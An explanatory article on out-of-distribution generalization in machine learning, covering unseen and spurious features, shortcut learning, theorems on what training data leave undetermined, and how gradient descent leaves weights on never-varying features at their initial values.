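# Why a learned model cannot weigh features it never saw in training, and how this causes failures on new data

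## What it means for a feature to be missing from training

Machine learning builds programs from examples. Engineers collect inputs whose correct answers they know, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The resulting program, called a learned model, often does very well on new examples that resemble the training examples, but much worse when conditions change. In some cases, the common explanation is correct: the new data contain a feature that never varied in training, so the model could not learn how much it matters. In other cases, including the best-known one, the feature varied throughout the training data, but the model learned the wrong weight for it.

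### Basic terms

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model's output can depend on, such as an animal's shape or the colour of the ground. It can be a single input number or a property of many together. For example, an image classifier receives pixels, and whether an animal stands on grass depends on many of them.

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, including how often each feature occurs and which other features it occurs with. The *test distribution* is the source of the examples on which people later evaluate or use the model. Much of the standard theory assumes that the two are the same, but the computer scientist Sara Beery told students in a 2024 lecture at MIT that this assumption "is never true in the real world". An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The term covers a photograph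 from a new camera, a species absent from training, and a familiar animal in an unusual place, so knowing that an input is OOD is not enough to tell which feature changed or whether training contained it.

Ordinary training follows a principle called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write the empirical risk of a model f on n examples as

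R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. Training looks for an f that makes this average small. It pools the examples from every *environment*, meaning every group of examples collected under the same conditions, such as one hospital or one camera site. The sum contains no term for any input outside the n examples, and a feature can influence the result only by making a difference to the losses on those examples.

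*Importance*, or reliance, is how much the model's output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies nearly the same quantity under the name counterfactual model behaviour, and distinguishes it from the scores that explanation tools assign to features after training. One popular tool, Integrated Gradients, multiplies an averaged slope of the model by the difference between the feature's value in the example and its value in a chosen baseline. If neither the example nor the baseline has the feature, the difference is zero and so is the score, however much the output would change if the feature appeared. The paper proves that, for a family of tools that includes Integrated Gradients, a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

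Other measures have the same limitation. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the model's loss after a feature's values are shuffled across examples, divided by its ordinary loss. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means no reliance. Shuffling a column of identical values leaves it unchanged, so a feature that never varied scores exactly 1 for every model.

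*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when features vary together, scrambling can produce "impossible data", such as children who are retired, and force the model to extrapolate. The paper therefore restricts the scrambling to stay close to the observed data. That is sensible for explaining predictions on familiar inputs. To understand failures on new inputs, however, we need to measure the extrapolated response, and importance as used here includes it.

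### Cows, camels and an ear tag

The standard example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). Most training photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. The trained network fails on cows standing on sandy beaches because it reached a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The table below uses made-up numbers for this example and adds a feature missing from training, an ear tag that no training animal wears.

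| Photograph | Body shape | Ground colour | Ear tag | Correct label | Number in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | green | no | cow | 495 |
| Camel on sand | camel | beige | no | camel | 495 |
| Cow on sand | cow | beige | no | cow | 5 |
| Camel on grass | camel | green | no | camel | 5 |
| Tagged cow on grass | cow | green | yes | cow | 0 |

The ear tag is an *unseen feature* because it has the same value in all 1,000 training photographs. The rules "go by body shape" and "go by body shape, but swap the answer if the animal wears a tag" both make no errors in training. They would also give the same answers on another million photographs of untagged animals.

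Body shape and ground colour are *tied features*, meaning that they varied, but nearly always together. A rule that uses ground colour alone gets 990 of the 1,000 photographs right, and the other ten are the only evidence against it. Without those ten, training would not establish how much weight to give each feature. It would still establish that shape, ground colour or some combination of the two predicts the label, which is more than it establishes about the tag.

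A cow on sand is a *rare combination* of common features. Cow shapes and sand each appear in 500 of the photographs, but only five photographs have both. Beery describes a real example from wildlife cameras. Raccoons appear mostly at night, and the model did much worse on daytime raccoons even though the training images included some.

The grassy-background failure therefore belongs with tied features and rare combinations, not with features literally missing from training. The model in the thought experiment had plenty of data about the ground and relies on the ground too much. In the ear tag example, the model has no data about the tag.

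This difference matters when people try to repair a model. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained over 10,000 models on twelve datasets and sorted the results by what had changed between training and test. One experiment rebalanced the examples used to train the final, classifying part of a network. Accuracy on the group the model served worst rose by 8.1 points where the main problem was a misleading correlation, but fell by 0.4 points where the test set had attributes that were absent from training. This fits the table, where rebalancing could repeat the five cows on sand but would have no tagged cow to repeat.

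*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across more than 100,000 models, whatever improved performance under one kind of change tended to help under the others too. Although this seems to conflict with the earlier finding, the two may be compatible. The best methods in the later study were simple data augmentations, which alter the training images to add variation the original data lacked, whereas rebalancing adds none.

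These researchers all use categories close to the ones above. Wiles and colleagues distinguish "spurious correlation", "low-data drift" and "unseen data shift". The last is a milder condition than the ear tag example, though its name could describe both. Their definition requires the attribute to have taken more than one value in training, so that a model has some chance to learn that the attribute does not matter, and only the particular value at test time is new. A cow on snow would qualify, since the ground had already been both green and beige, but the ear tag would not.

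The line between a new value and a new feature depends on how the input is described. White ground could equally be treated as a separate yes-or-no feature that never varied in training. In a photograph, a yellow tag also consists of yellowish pixels, which are common in sand. Weights that were adjusted in training may well respond to the tag, in ways that no training example tested.

Body shape is a *core feature* because its relation to the correct answer holds both in training and in use. Ground colour is a *spurious feature* because it goes with the correct answer in training but not reliably in use. "Green means cow" is a *shortcut*, a rule built on a spurious feature that works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any non-causal correlation,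 even a stable one like that between the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter machine learning definition, reserving the word for a feature that, during training, carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks. Ground colour in the table does not meet this definition, because body shape alone determines the label in all 1,000 photographs, so ground colour adds no information. If a model still relies on it, that reliance must come from something in the learner, perhaps because a large patch of green is easier to detect than an outline.

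### A loose claim and an exact one

A model cannot give an unseen feature an importance learned from data. The feature may still have some importance in the finished model, but that importance comes from the *learner's default*, meaning whatever behaviour the architecture, starting weights, regularisation (penalties that favour simpler solutions) and optimiser produce where the data provide no information. People usually state the idea more loosely, saying that a model gives an unseen feature no importance. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes a broader claim, that even today's largest models "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data".

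*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example with two variables. Let x₁ be the body shape, 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let x₂ be the ear tag, 1 if the animal wears one and 0 if it doesn't. The correct answer is always x₁, and x₂ = 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁ XOR x₂", which returns x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite when x₂ is 1, then fits the training data perfectly. If every animal in the test set wears a tag, the rule is wrong every time. It gives the tag as much importance as a feature can have, because changing the tag alone reverses the answer. The loose claim is therefore false of this rule, but the exact claim is still true because nothing in the training data put that importance there.

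A learner that prefers rules with few features would return plain x₁ from the same data, and the loose claim is true of that model. Like the reversal, however, its zero weight on ear tags was not learned from the data. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that success on a new distribution depends partly on "which hypotheses the learning algorithm favors as defaults". Neural networks may fall between these extremes. A weight whose input is always zero keeps its starting value, usually a small random number, unless regularisation shrinks it.

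A model can also be right to give a feature zero importance. If farmers tag both cows and camels, the tag doesn't help tell them apart, and the model should ignore it. But if farmers tag only cows, a model that ignores tags loses a useful clue, which matters when fog hides the animal's outline. Errors arise when the default importance is too high or too low for how useful the feature actually is in use.

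### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show that the training data do not determine how a model treats the tag, by constructing rules that agree on every training example but treat the tag differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, makes the general point that perfect behaviour on the inputs that the training distribution can produce need not constrain behaviour on the inputs met in deployment. Such results do not depend on the details of any one dataset, but for the same reason they cannot predict which of the compatible rules a particular network will learn. Predicting that requires further assumptions about the learner, which need to be checked against real networks.

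Controlled experiments provide part of that check. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data from two hidden features and set separately how reliably each one predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. They trained networks on 3,200 examples, then probed them with 900 inputs spread evenly over the combinations of the two features, including those that were rare in training. They compared the networks' answers with those of a statistically optimal classifier and found that a network can prefer the less reliable feature if it is easy enough to extract. Because they had built the data, they could trace this preference to its cause. Artificial data do not show how often this happens in practice, though. Both features also varied in training, so the result applies to tied features. Testing the exact claim requires an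 experiment that holds a feature constant throughout training and switches it on afterwards.

Field observation, by contrast, shows that models fail in places where people want to use them, and by how much, but it seldom isolates the reason. Beery explains that wildlife cameras differ in background, angle, use of infrared or colour, and local mix of species. Jeon and colleagues similarly note that iWildCam, a widely used collection of such images, combines new camera sites with very uneven numbers of each animal. A drop in accuracy at a new site could therefore come from an unseen feature, a broken tie, a rare combination or all three.

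The most direct way to tell whether a feature was missing would be to check whether it ever varied in the training data. With 1,000 photographs, this might take an afternoon. It is often impossible with a *foundation model*, a large model that a company trains on a vast general collection and then adapts to particular tasks. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that outsiders can often observe only part of the data from the first stage of training, or none of it. Each later stage also has its own distribution, so an input may be out-of-distribution for one stage and ordinary for another. For example, an ear tag may be missing from the thousand cow and camel photographs used for adaptation but common in the web images used earlier. The benchmark *OODBench* (2026) found that ten leading models that take both images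 and text all scored lower on its harder out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones, but such a drop does not by itself show that any feature was missing from their training data.

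## Theorems on what training data leave undecided

### A red pixel and a green emerald

Suppose a neural network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Aaronson and colleagues ask what the network will do when that pixel is yellow. The rules "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" both fit the training data perfectly, but the second reverses the answer whenever the pixel is yellow. A network can represent the two rules almost equally easily.

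The pixel is an unseen feature, like the ear tag, but it is more unsettling because nobody would think to check it. Any finite set of photographs has a vast number of properties that never vary. A useful model has to ignore almost all of them, without any evidence that it should.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in 1946 as the "new riddle of induction". In Aaronson and colleagues' version, the invented word *grue* means "green until 1 January 2030, and blue thereafter". Every emerald examined so far was green, and it was also grue because it was examined before 2030. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours for 2031. The date corresponds to the pixel, since no observation so far has a date after 2029.

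Goodman argued that simplicity depends on vocabulary, so Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, cannot by itself rule out grue as needlessly complicated. If *bleen* means "blue until 2030, and green thereafter", people who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would have to define green as "grue until 2030, and bleen thereafter", and green would seem contrived to them. Aaronson and colleagues make the same point about networks. An engineer could design a family of models in which "cat XOR pixel colour" is easy to express and "cat" is complicated. A learner using that family would pick the XOR rule from the same photographs.

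They propose taking the features as given and counting how many a rule uses. "Green" depends on one feature, the kind of stone, while "grue" depends on the stone and the date. This favours the sensible rule, but Goodman's objection still applies to the list of features. Suppose a camera recorded whether "cat XOR pixel colour" is true, instead of recording the animal. The XOR rule would then use one feature and "cat" would use two. Preferring rules with few features gives good results only if a person or the learner's design has already chosen good features.

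### How much extra data a shift requires

The classical result for training and test examples from the same distribution, which Blumer and coauthors proved in 1989, concerns a learner that chooses a rule h from some class H, where h agrees with the true rule f on all m training examples. If

m ≥ C · (VCdim(H)/ε) · log(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. C is a constant. VCdim(H), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is: it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way.

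To cover a change of distribution, Aaronson and colleagues use a quantity called the weight ratio:

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of P_train(E) / P_test(E), over all events E with P_test(E) ≥ ε.

An event is any set of inputs, such as "photographs of cows on sand". A small ρ means that some event common in the test was rare in training. If h and f disagree on a fraction ε of test inputs, they disagree on at least a fraction ερ of training inputs. A learner can therefore detect the disagreement with enough training data, and the theorem for shifted distributions is the classical one with ερ in place of ε.

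In the cow and camel table, cows on sand and camels on grass together make up 1% of the training photographs. If all four combinations of animal and ground are equally common in the test, these two make up 50% of it. The ratio is 0.02, so the bound requires about 50 times as many photographs as without the shift, and slightly more because of the logarithm. Collecting that many may be expensive, but it is feasible.

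With the yellow pixel, the ratio ρ is zero, because photographs with a yellow pixel have probability 0 in training and probability 1 in the test. The required number of examples grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, and at zero the theorem gives no guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues think that most of the cases that matter in practice may be like this, with test inputs that could never have occurred in training.

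### A guarantee for rules that use few features

Their way forward is to require the distributions to overlap only on the features that matter. Call a rule *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n available features, and write Feat(h) for the set of features that h depends on. Assume that the true rule f is k-sparse, and let H_k be the class of rules that the learner can apply to any k features once it has chosen them. The theorem requires

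m ≥ C · ((VCdim(H_k) + k · log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε))

training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all of them then has an error of at most ε on the test distribution. The condition is that the features in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f), which are those used by the learned rule or the true one, have the same joint distribution in training and test. All other features may change arbitrarily.

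The term k · log n accounts for not knowing in advance which k of the n candidate features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose them, and the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of that number. Increasing the number of candidate features from a thousand to a million therefore only doubles this term.

To prove this, we split each input into x_A, the features in A, and x_B, the rest. Neither h nor f depends on x_B, so x_A alone determines whether they agree. Since x_A has the same distribution in training and test, h and f disagree equally often in both. The classical theorem, applied to the class of k-sparse rules, limits this disagreement to ε in training, so the same limit holds in test.

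The XOR rule shows that matching the training and test distributions on the features the true rule uses is not enough. The true rule, "cat", depends only on the animal, and the mix of cats and dogs can be the same in training and test. But if the learner has picked "cat XOR pixel colour", the pixel is in Feat(h) and its distribution has changed completely, so the guarantee does not apply. It does apply if the learner has picked "cat", even when the test images have yellow pixels. The two rules perform identically on the training data but transfer to different sets of test distributions.

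The features in A must also match jointly, because features that are tied in training may not be tied in the test data. Suppose every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. The true rule uses body shape and the learned rule uses ground colour. Each depends on a single feature, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either. If the test set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with half of each on grass and half on sand, then shape and colour are each still split evenly, as in training. But they are no longer tied, so the learned rule is wrong half the time.

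Few real tasks are sparse in the raw inputs. Whether a photograph shows a cat, for example, depends on thousands of pixels. Aaronson and colleagues prove a second version for rules that depend on a few directions in input space, where each direction may combine many inputs. The training and test data must match along the directions that either rule uses. This version also removes part of Goodman's difficulty, because rotating the coordinates no longer changes which rules count as simple. Recodings that are not rotations, such as recoding an animal as "cat XOR pixel colour", still can.

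Another extension drops the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect. For a rule that minimises the training error, given enough examples, the test error is at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε.

Here opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the class can reach, r is a lower limit on the weight ratio for the relevant features, and λ is the lowest total of training and test error that a single rule can achieve. Nobody can calculate λ from the training data, because it depends on the correct answers for the test data. The bound is therefore useful only to someone who has other grounds for believing that one rule works on both the training and test data.

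### Training on California and testing on Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also looked for an effect of sparsity in real data. They used US census survey records for 2024 to train models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They kept only people in the 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 people in California for training and validation and 58,797 in Texas for testing. Each person had 711 input columns, of which 287 came from the standard feature set for this task.

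The model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. They trained it with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. Relaxing the penalty in 17 steps added more and more features to the model. The table gives some of the results, averaged over five random splits of the California data. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on higher earners and the accuracy on lower earners.

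| Features with non-zero weight | Validation accuracy in California | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52.2 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 101.6 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 310.8 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 603.6 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 671.8 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 701.8 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at 86.8% with about 101 features and falls to 77.3% in the largest model, which has about 702. Validation accuracy in California stays near 87.6% over the same range, so someone with only Californian data would have had no reason to prefer the smaller model.

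The paper describes this as an association between sparsity and performance, and that caution is justified. The larger models did include features whose distributions differed more between the two states. But the paper measures each feature separately, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions, and the features used by the true rule were unknown. Most of the fall in the table comes between 604 and 702 features, where the number of features changes little but the penalty becomes a thousand times weaker, so larger weights may be responsible as well as additional features.

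The experiment also does not test features that were missing from training, because the researchers dropped any category that appeared only in Texas. Nearly all the features that hurt the model's performance had varied in California, and the model had given them weights that worked there.

### What unlabelled test inputs can add

The California model saw nothing from Texas before the test, but engineers often have plenty of inputs from the new setting and lack only the correct answers. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies this case. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the test distribution, and may use both in any way.

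"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" examines three assumptions that researchers often make to justify transferring a model. The first, *covariate shift*, is that any given input has the same chance of each label in training and test, so only the mix of inputs changes. The second is that the two sets of inputs are similar, meaning that no region defined by the rules the learner can choose from is much more common in one set than in the other. The third is that at least one of those rules does well on both distributions. The paper proves that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success for any algorithm that has no labels from the test distribution.

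The red pixel example shows how the guarantee fails when the inputs are not similar. A cat is still a cat when the pixel turns yellow, so covariate shift holds, and the rule "cat" does well on both distributions. Both assumptions would also hold if the true rule were "cat XOR pixel colour". Unlabelled photographs with yellow pixels would show the learner that the pixel had changed, but not whether the change reverses the answer.

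Ben-David and colleagues place examples along a line to study the case where the inputs are similar but no single rule works on both distributions. Training examples sit at ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on, all labelled 0, and test examples sit at 0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on, all labelled 1. The learner may use only threshold rules, which give the label 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially because no point occurs in both sets, and with a small enough ξ the two sets cover the line almost identically. A threshold rule that fits the training data perfectly gets every test point wrong, except possibly the one at 0.

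This arrangement is artificial, and few real problems have labels that alternate so finely. But it shows that test inputs can closely resemble training inputs even when the labels of one set give no information about the labels of the other. Ben-David and colleagues add that the result still holds if the missing points have a very small probability in training, so it is not enough that every test input could in principle have appeared there.

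They reach a similar conclusion about reweighting, which gives more influence to the training examples that resemble the test inputs. They describe pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart using any of the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

### Why three candidate rules are enough

The older "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner can do well against every possible labelling of the world. A sceptic might object that such results set the learner too hard a problem, since the world is not arbitrary. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection with a theorem on generalising outside the training distribution's *support*, the set of inputs it can produce. The limit it proves holds even when the learner knows in advance that the truth is one of just three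 rules.

The theorem concerns a countably infinite set of inputs, such as all finite strings of text, each with positive probability in the test. For any class of three or more yes-or-no rules, there are a training distribution covering infinitely many inputs and a fixed error level ε > 0 such that, for every learner and every sample size, at least one rule in the class, if it were the truth, would leave the learner with an error above ε at least half the time.

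This is because three rules have only two possible answers on any input, so at least two of them agree. There are infinitely many inputs and only three possible pairs of rules, so some pair, say f and g, must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training distribution produces only those inputs, the training data look the same whether f or g is true, however many examples the learner receives.

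Let p be the probability that f and g disagree on a test input. It is positive because every input can occur in the test. On each input where they disagree, the learner's answer is wrong under at least one of the two rules, so its errors under f and g add up to at least p, and one of them must be at least p/2. This holds for every possible sample. So for at least one of the two rules, the learner's error is p/2 or more with probability at least 1/2 when the sample is drawn at random.

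The photographs with red pixels are an everyday example of this construction, because they are exactly the inputs on which "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" agree. Yang and colleagues also prove that a finite number of examples is enough, whichever rule is true, if the training distribution gives every input positive probability and the class of rules is finite. This is compatible with the warning from Ben-David and colleagues about tiny probabilities, because the number is finite for any given training distribution but can be enormous when the decisive inputs are very rare.

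These theorems concern the worst case. They show that an unfavourable training distribution exists for every class of three or more rules, not that a typical dataset is unfavourable. Some combinations of rules and training data do determine the answers on new inputs. For instance, Yang and colleagues cite a result on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. If the true rule is an automaton with at most q states, then the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine its answers on strings of every length. This result relies on a strong assumption about the rule and a training set that contains the revealing strings. A different training set could leave the answer undecided, even with the same rules.

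### Familiar features at unfamiliar values

A similar problem arises when a feature varies in training, but only over a limited range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained networks on the sine function between −π and π. Its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial stays within about 1.1% of the sine curve over this range. Beyond π, the sine keeps oscillating while the polynomial grows towards infinity.

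A network that received the raw number x had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs wrap the number line around a circle, so every new value of x lands on a point already covered in training. The improvement came from the researchers' knowledge that the function repeats. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's answers would have been off by 99.8%.

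They also prove a limit on any method of choosing between two such candidates from data inside the training range. Let ε_W be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the candidates within that range, σ the standard deviation of the noise in the measurements, and n the number of measurements. Whatever the method, its chance of choosing correctly, for whichever candidate is harder for it to recognise, is at most

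Φ(√n · ε_W / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero and approaches 1 for large values. With 100 measurements, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 1, the limit is 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. With a million measurements it is so close to 100% that it no longer constrains anything. More data can therefore separate candidates that differ slightly inside the range. When they do not differ there at all, as with the two rules about cats, the limit is 50% for every n.

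The sine experiment had no noise, so this limit does not explain its result. In principle, its training data distinguished the sine from the polynomial, but ordinary practice often failed to do so. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four ways of presenting x to the model using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test. They picked the periodic one in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial one in the rest. When they instead held back a strip just outside the training range, where the candidates' predictions begin to differ, they picked the periodic one every time.

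That remedy works because x is continuous, so a little data from just past the edge of the training data is informative about what lies further out. A yes-or-no feature has no such edge, so finding out what effect an ear tag has requires photographs of animals with ear tags. Training on data from several environments can sometimes supply the missing variation.

The same pattern appears in real measurements of planets. Models learned to predict how long a planet takes to orbit its star from 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and were tested on 481 planets with wider orbits. A network that received the raw distance and stellar mass had an error of 6.9% on the nearer planets and 79.0% on the distant ones. Linear regression on the logarithms of the same two quantities had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets, and its exponent for the distance was 1.493,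 close to the 1.5 in Kepler's third law. A network that received the logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on the distant planets. Good inputs were not enough, because the model also had to extend straight lines beyond the training data.

### A variable that nobody recorded

All of these arguments depend on the assumptions that the recorded inputs and labels are the learner's only evidence about a feature, and that a feature missing from the inputs leaves no evidence. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) describes an exception. In its example, a hospital laboratory records patients' lifestyle (X₁), a blood test (X₂) and a disease outcome (Y). A research laboratory records the same blood test and genetic information (X₃), but not the outcome. The task is to predict Y from X₂ and X₃, although nobody has recorded X₃ and Y for the same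 patient.

Guo and colleagues prove that the obvious approach fails. The correct model for the research laboratory must give the same average prediction as the hospital's model for any given blood test, but infinitely many models do, including some that are arbitrarily far from the correct one.

There is another source of information in the hospital's errors. Genes affected the hospital's patients even though the hospital did not record them, so part of what looks like random error in its predictions is really the effect of X₃. Take a simple case in which

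Y = X₁ + X₂ + a·X₃ + noise,

and the unknown number a is the importance of the genetic variable. The best model without X₃ replaces it with its average, μ₃. What remains as error, called the residual, is a·(X₃ − μ₃) + noise.

Guo and colleagues cube the residuals and average them. If the noise is symmetric, its cubes average to zero, which leaves a³ times the average of (X₃ − μ₃)³. The research laboratory can measure the average of (X₃ − μ₃)³ from its genetic data. If it equals 2, and the hospital's cubed residuals average 54, then a³ = 27 and a = 3. Squaring the residuals would not work as well, because the squared noise does not average to zero and a² is the same whether a is positive or negative.

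The same idea works when the effect of X₃ depends on the other variables. Averaging the cubed residuals separately for each combination of x₁ and x₂ gives the slope of Y with respect to X₃ at that combination. The calculation is exact for functions in a certain family that are linear in X₃, and approximate for other smooth functions.

The assumptions are demanding. The three causes must be independent of one another and of the noise, which must add to Y. X₃ must have the same distribution in both places and must be observed in the second. Its distribution must also be skewed, because if it is symmetric, the average of (X₃ − μ₃)³ is zero and the equation gives no information about a.

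Guo and colleagues tested the method on artificial data that met these conditions, with 10,000 examples from the first setting and five random functions of each type. The table gives the average squared prediction error. The "full data" column is for a model trained on plentiful joint records of X₂, X₃ and Y, and the last column is for a model that ignores X₃.

| How Y depends on the causes | Full data | Residual method | X₃ ignored |
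|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Sum with interactions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Interactions and squares | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| Random smooth functions, including X₃ squared | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.46 |

On these averages, the method recovers about 91% of the improvement that full data would give over ignoring X₃ when there are interactions, and about 62% in the hardest case. These percentages are rough because the results varied a lot from function to function. In a separate comparison, the method also beat a model trained directly on joint records when that model had fewer than about 100 of them. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept and do not claim that it is robust on real data.

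The exception narrows the claim, because a feature missing from a model's inputs can still leave evidence of its importance if it varied among the training examples and affected their labels. The exception does not cover a feature that never varied. Suppose that none of the hospital's patients carries a certain gene variant, while a tenth of the research laboratory's subjects do. The variant cannot have influenced any outcome at the hospital, so it adds nothing to the cubed residuals, and the equation returns an importance of zero however dangerous the variant is.

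## What gradient descent does to the weight on an unseen feature

The theorems show that training data can fail to determine a feature's effect, but every trained network still responds to that feature in some definite way. That response depends on the training procedure, which for nearly all neural networks is some form of *gradient descent*. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For a feature that never varied in training, the outcome is simple enough to work out by hand.

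### Why the updates stay in the span of the training inputs

Consider one unit in the first layer of a network. It multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and an intercept b, and passes on the sum z = w·x + b. Write δᵢ for the error term, the rate at which the loss on example i changes as z changes. Each weight affects z in proportion to the input number it multiplies, so the gradient of that loss with respect to the weight vector w is δᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent on n examples is then

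w ← w − (η/n) · Σ δᵢxᵢ,

where η is the step size.

Everything complicated about the network, including its later layers and its loss function, enters through δᵢ. But δᵢ is a single number, so it can stretch, shrink or reverse xᵢ but cannot turn it in a new direction. Adding up all the steps gives

w_end = w_start + Σ αᵢxᵢ

for some numbers αᵢ. The total change lies in the *span* of the training inputs, meaning all the directions that adding and scaling training inputs can build. Any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training input is still there at the end, unchanged.

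Suppose the ear tag in the cow and camel photographs is an input that equals 0 in all 1,000 training examples. Every photograph then contributes δᵢ · 0 = 0 to the update of the ear tag's weight at every step, so the weight stays at its initial value.

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, show that the same relation holds for any fully connected layer, where x is the layer's input from the one below. A network that learns a second task tends to forget the first, so they restrict the new updates to directions perpendicular to the main inputs of the old task. The old inputs have almost no component in those directions, so changing the weights there barely affects the old outputs, and training on the old task barely changed those weights.

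If the weights start at zero, only the sum Σ αᵢxᵢ is left. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) notes that a linear model trained this way often ends at the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data exactly. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) finds that, for least squares, several common variants of gradient descent also reach this solution, including those that use momentum or train on a few examples at a time. But small weights don't guarantee good predictions, and the 2016 paper calls the minimum-norm idea only "a very small piece" of the explanation for why networks generalise.

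### A frozen weight and a constant feature

Take a linear model with two inputs and no intercept, trained with squared error on the examples (1, 0), with target +1, and (−1, 0), with target −1. The second feature is 0 in both examples. Suppose random initialization sets the weights to (0, 0.3).

The errors push the first weight from 0 towards 1, where both examples fit exactly. The second weight stays at 0.3, so the trained model is (1, 0.3). On the test input (1, −5) it gives

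1 · 1 + 0.3 · (−5) = −0.5.

The first feature indicates a positive answer, but the random starting weight reverses the sign. More training does not help because both training errors are already zero. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) states the general rule that gradient descent started outside the span cannot reach the minimum-norm solution.

Training from (0, 0) gives the weights (1, 0) and a score of +1 on the same test input, which is correct if the second feature is irrelevant. If the true rule is to add the two features, the correct score is −4, so this model gets the sign wrong, while the model trained from the random start gets the sign right by chance.

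With the logistic loss, which is usual for classification, the error never reaches zero, so the first weight keeps growing. It passes 1.5 after ten steps of size 0.25 on the summed loss, and the test input (1, −5) then gets a positive score. But the growth is only logarithmic. An input of (1, −50) needs a first weight above 15, which takes about 6.5 million steps. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that in linear networks generally, the influence of the starting weights on classification eventually disappears with this kind of loss, but very slowly.

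A feature can also be constant at a value other than zero. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) with target 2 and (−1, 2) with target 0, and the model has an intercept. Everything starts at zero. To fit both examples, the first weight must be 1, and the second weight w₂ and the intercept b must satisfy

2w₂ + b = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of w₂ and b fit the training data. At each step, w₂ receives twice the update that b does, because w₂'s input is 2 and b acts like a weight whose input is always 1. They therefore end in a 2 to 1 ratio, with w₂ = 0.4 and b = 0.2. If the constant feature later changes from 2 to 5, every output rises by 0.4 · 3 = 1.2.

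Nothing in the data supports that rise, since the model with w₂ = 0 and b = 1 fits equally well and its prediction would not change. A model started at zero therefore ignores an unseen feature only if that feature was zero throughout training. If the feature was fixed at another value, gradient descent puts part of the intercept into its weight.

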